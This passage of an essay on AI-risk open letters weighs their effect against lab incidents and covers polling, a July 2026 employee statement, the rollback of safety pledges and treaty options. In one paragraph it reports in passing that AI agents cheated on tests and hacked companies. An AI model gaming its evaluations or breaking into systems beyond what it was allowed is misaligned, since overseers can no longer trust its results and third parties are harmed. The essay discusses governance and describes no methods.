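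The campaigners have sometimes overstated what their own figures show. Hardin reports that only 5% of respondents in the institute's poll supported the existing, largely unregulated development of AI. Max Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". But the 95% would include people who were unsure, and someone might want rules for chatbots without having any opinion about superintelligence. The 64% who wanted developers to wait are a better measure of support for the statement.

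Survey experiments have tested the complaint that the 2023 letters' talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI already does. In experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed some participants headlines about catastrophic risk. The headlines did not make people less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more than catastrophe did. The experiments do not show whether letters about extinction distract legislators, who have less time than survey respondents and have to choose which bill to write first.

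### Incidents or signatures?

The effect of the July 2026 statement is even harder to isolate, because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier. That month Hassabis also proposed a standards body for AI, and more than 200 economists, researchers and executives warned of AI's economic effects, according to CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026). Axios attributes growing support for government action to a series of disclosures by the laboratories. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* recounts how participants in the debate became more alarmed in August as more details of OpenAI's failures emerged.

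Politicians treated the incidents as the stronger argument. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot". Gottheimer cited both the incidents and the employees. Axios reported that Altman said in July the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. Without the attack, the same statement would probably have had a much smaller effect.

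The signatories' vocabulary spread. Amodei used "pace the frontier" as the title of his September essay, and the UN Secretary-General called for "responsible pacing" the same month. This made it easier to discuss options between full speed and a halt. It may also have made it respectable for executives to support a slowdown, since Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei within hours. But Altman had told White House officials about the need to slow down before the statement appeared, so the statement may mainly have let him say so more openly.

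The administration's position barely changed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won’t pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The employees had not requested a pause, but Bessent's objection supports their actual request. If fear of Chinese cheating rules out a pause, the obstacle is a lack of tools for checking on China.

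### Signing without acting

Signing an open letter can take the place of action, because an endorsement earns a company goodwill immediately, while the bill that would test its sincerity may never reach a vote. Shortly before the July statement appeared, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In September, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, complained that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

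A few people did more than sign. Jacob Coxon, who was on the July list, quit Anthropic and the industry in September, though one resignation won't slow a company with thousands of staff. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who had also signed, said Coxon was right about the danger but stayed because he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

Employees have much more power when they threaten to leave together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter to its board, threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. He was back within days. The July signatories were a far smaller share of their companies' staff, made no threat, and addressed their statement to a government, which does not depend on them for its work.

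Letters can also provoke a backlash. The competition lawsuit over the companies' public agreement to slow down may make executives reluctant to sign anything jointly. Letters that predict disaster become less persuasive if the disaster doesn't come, and politicians who took a risk because of one may hesitate the next time.

### Better for a treaty than for a voluntary pause

A voluntary pause needs a few companies to stop at almost the same time. Their leaders already know that their rivals are worried, so another statement of concern adds little. They don't know whether those rivals would stop, and none of the six letters committed its signatories to anything. A joint letter in which every company promised a conditional pause would do more. It would serve the same purpose as the organiser in Granovetter's example, who publishes the names only when there are enough of them.

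A treaty or a legally required pause needs officials who will propose it and voters who will accept it, and letters are better at influencing both groups. Letters can also win support for preparatory work, such as funding for verification, which an official can approve without halting anything. The employees' request was sensible for this reason. Einstein, too, asked for something Roosevelt could begin at little expense, while Szilard's later petition asked Truman to hold back a weapon he was ready to use.

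But American employees have little influence in Beijing, and a treaty that binds only the United States would be worthless. The red-lines call is a better model here because prominent Chinese figures signed it, though it did not propose a specific prohibition for the two governments to negotiate. Researchers at leading American and Chinese companies could write a joint letter asking both governments to test the same inspection equipment. This would give officials on each side some evidence that the other side's experts were worried too.
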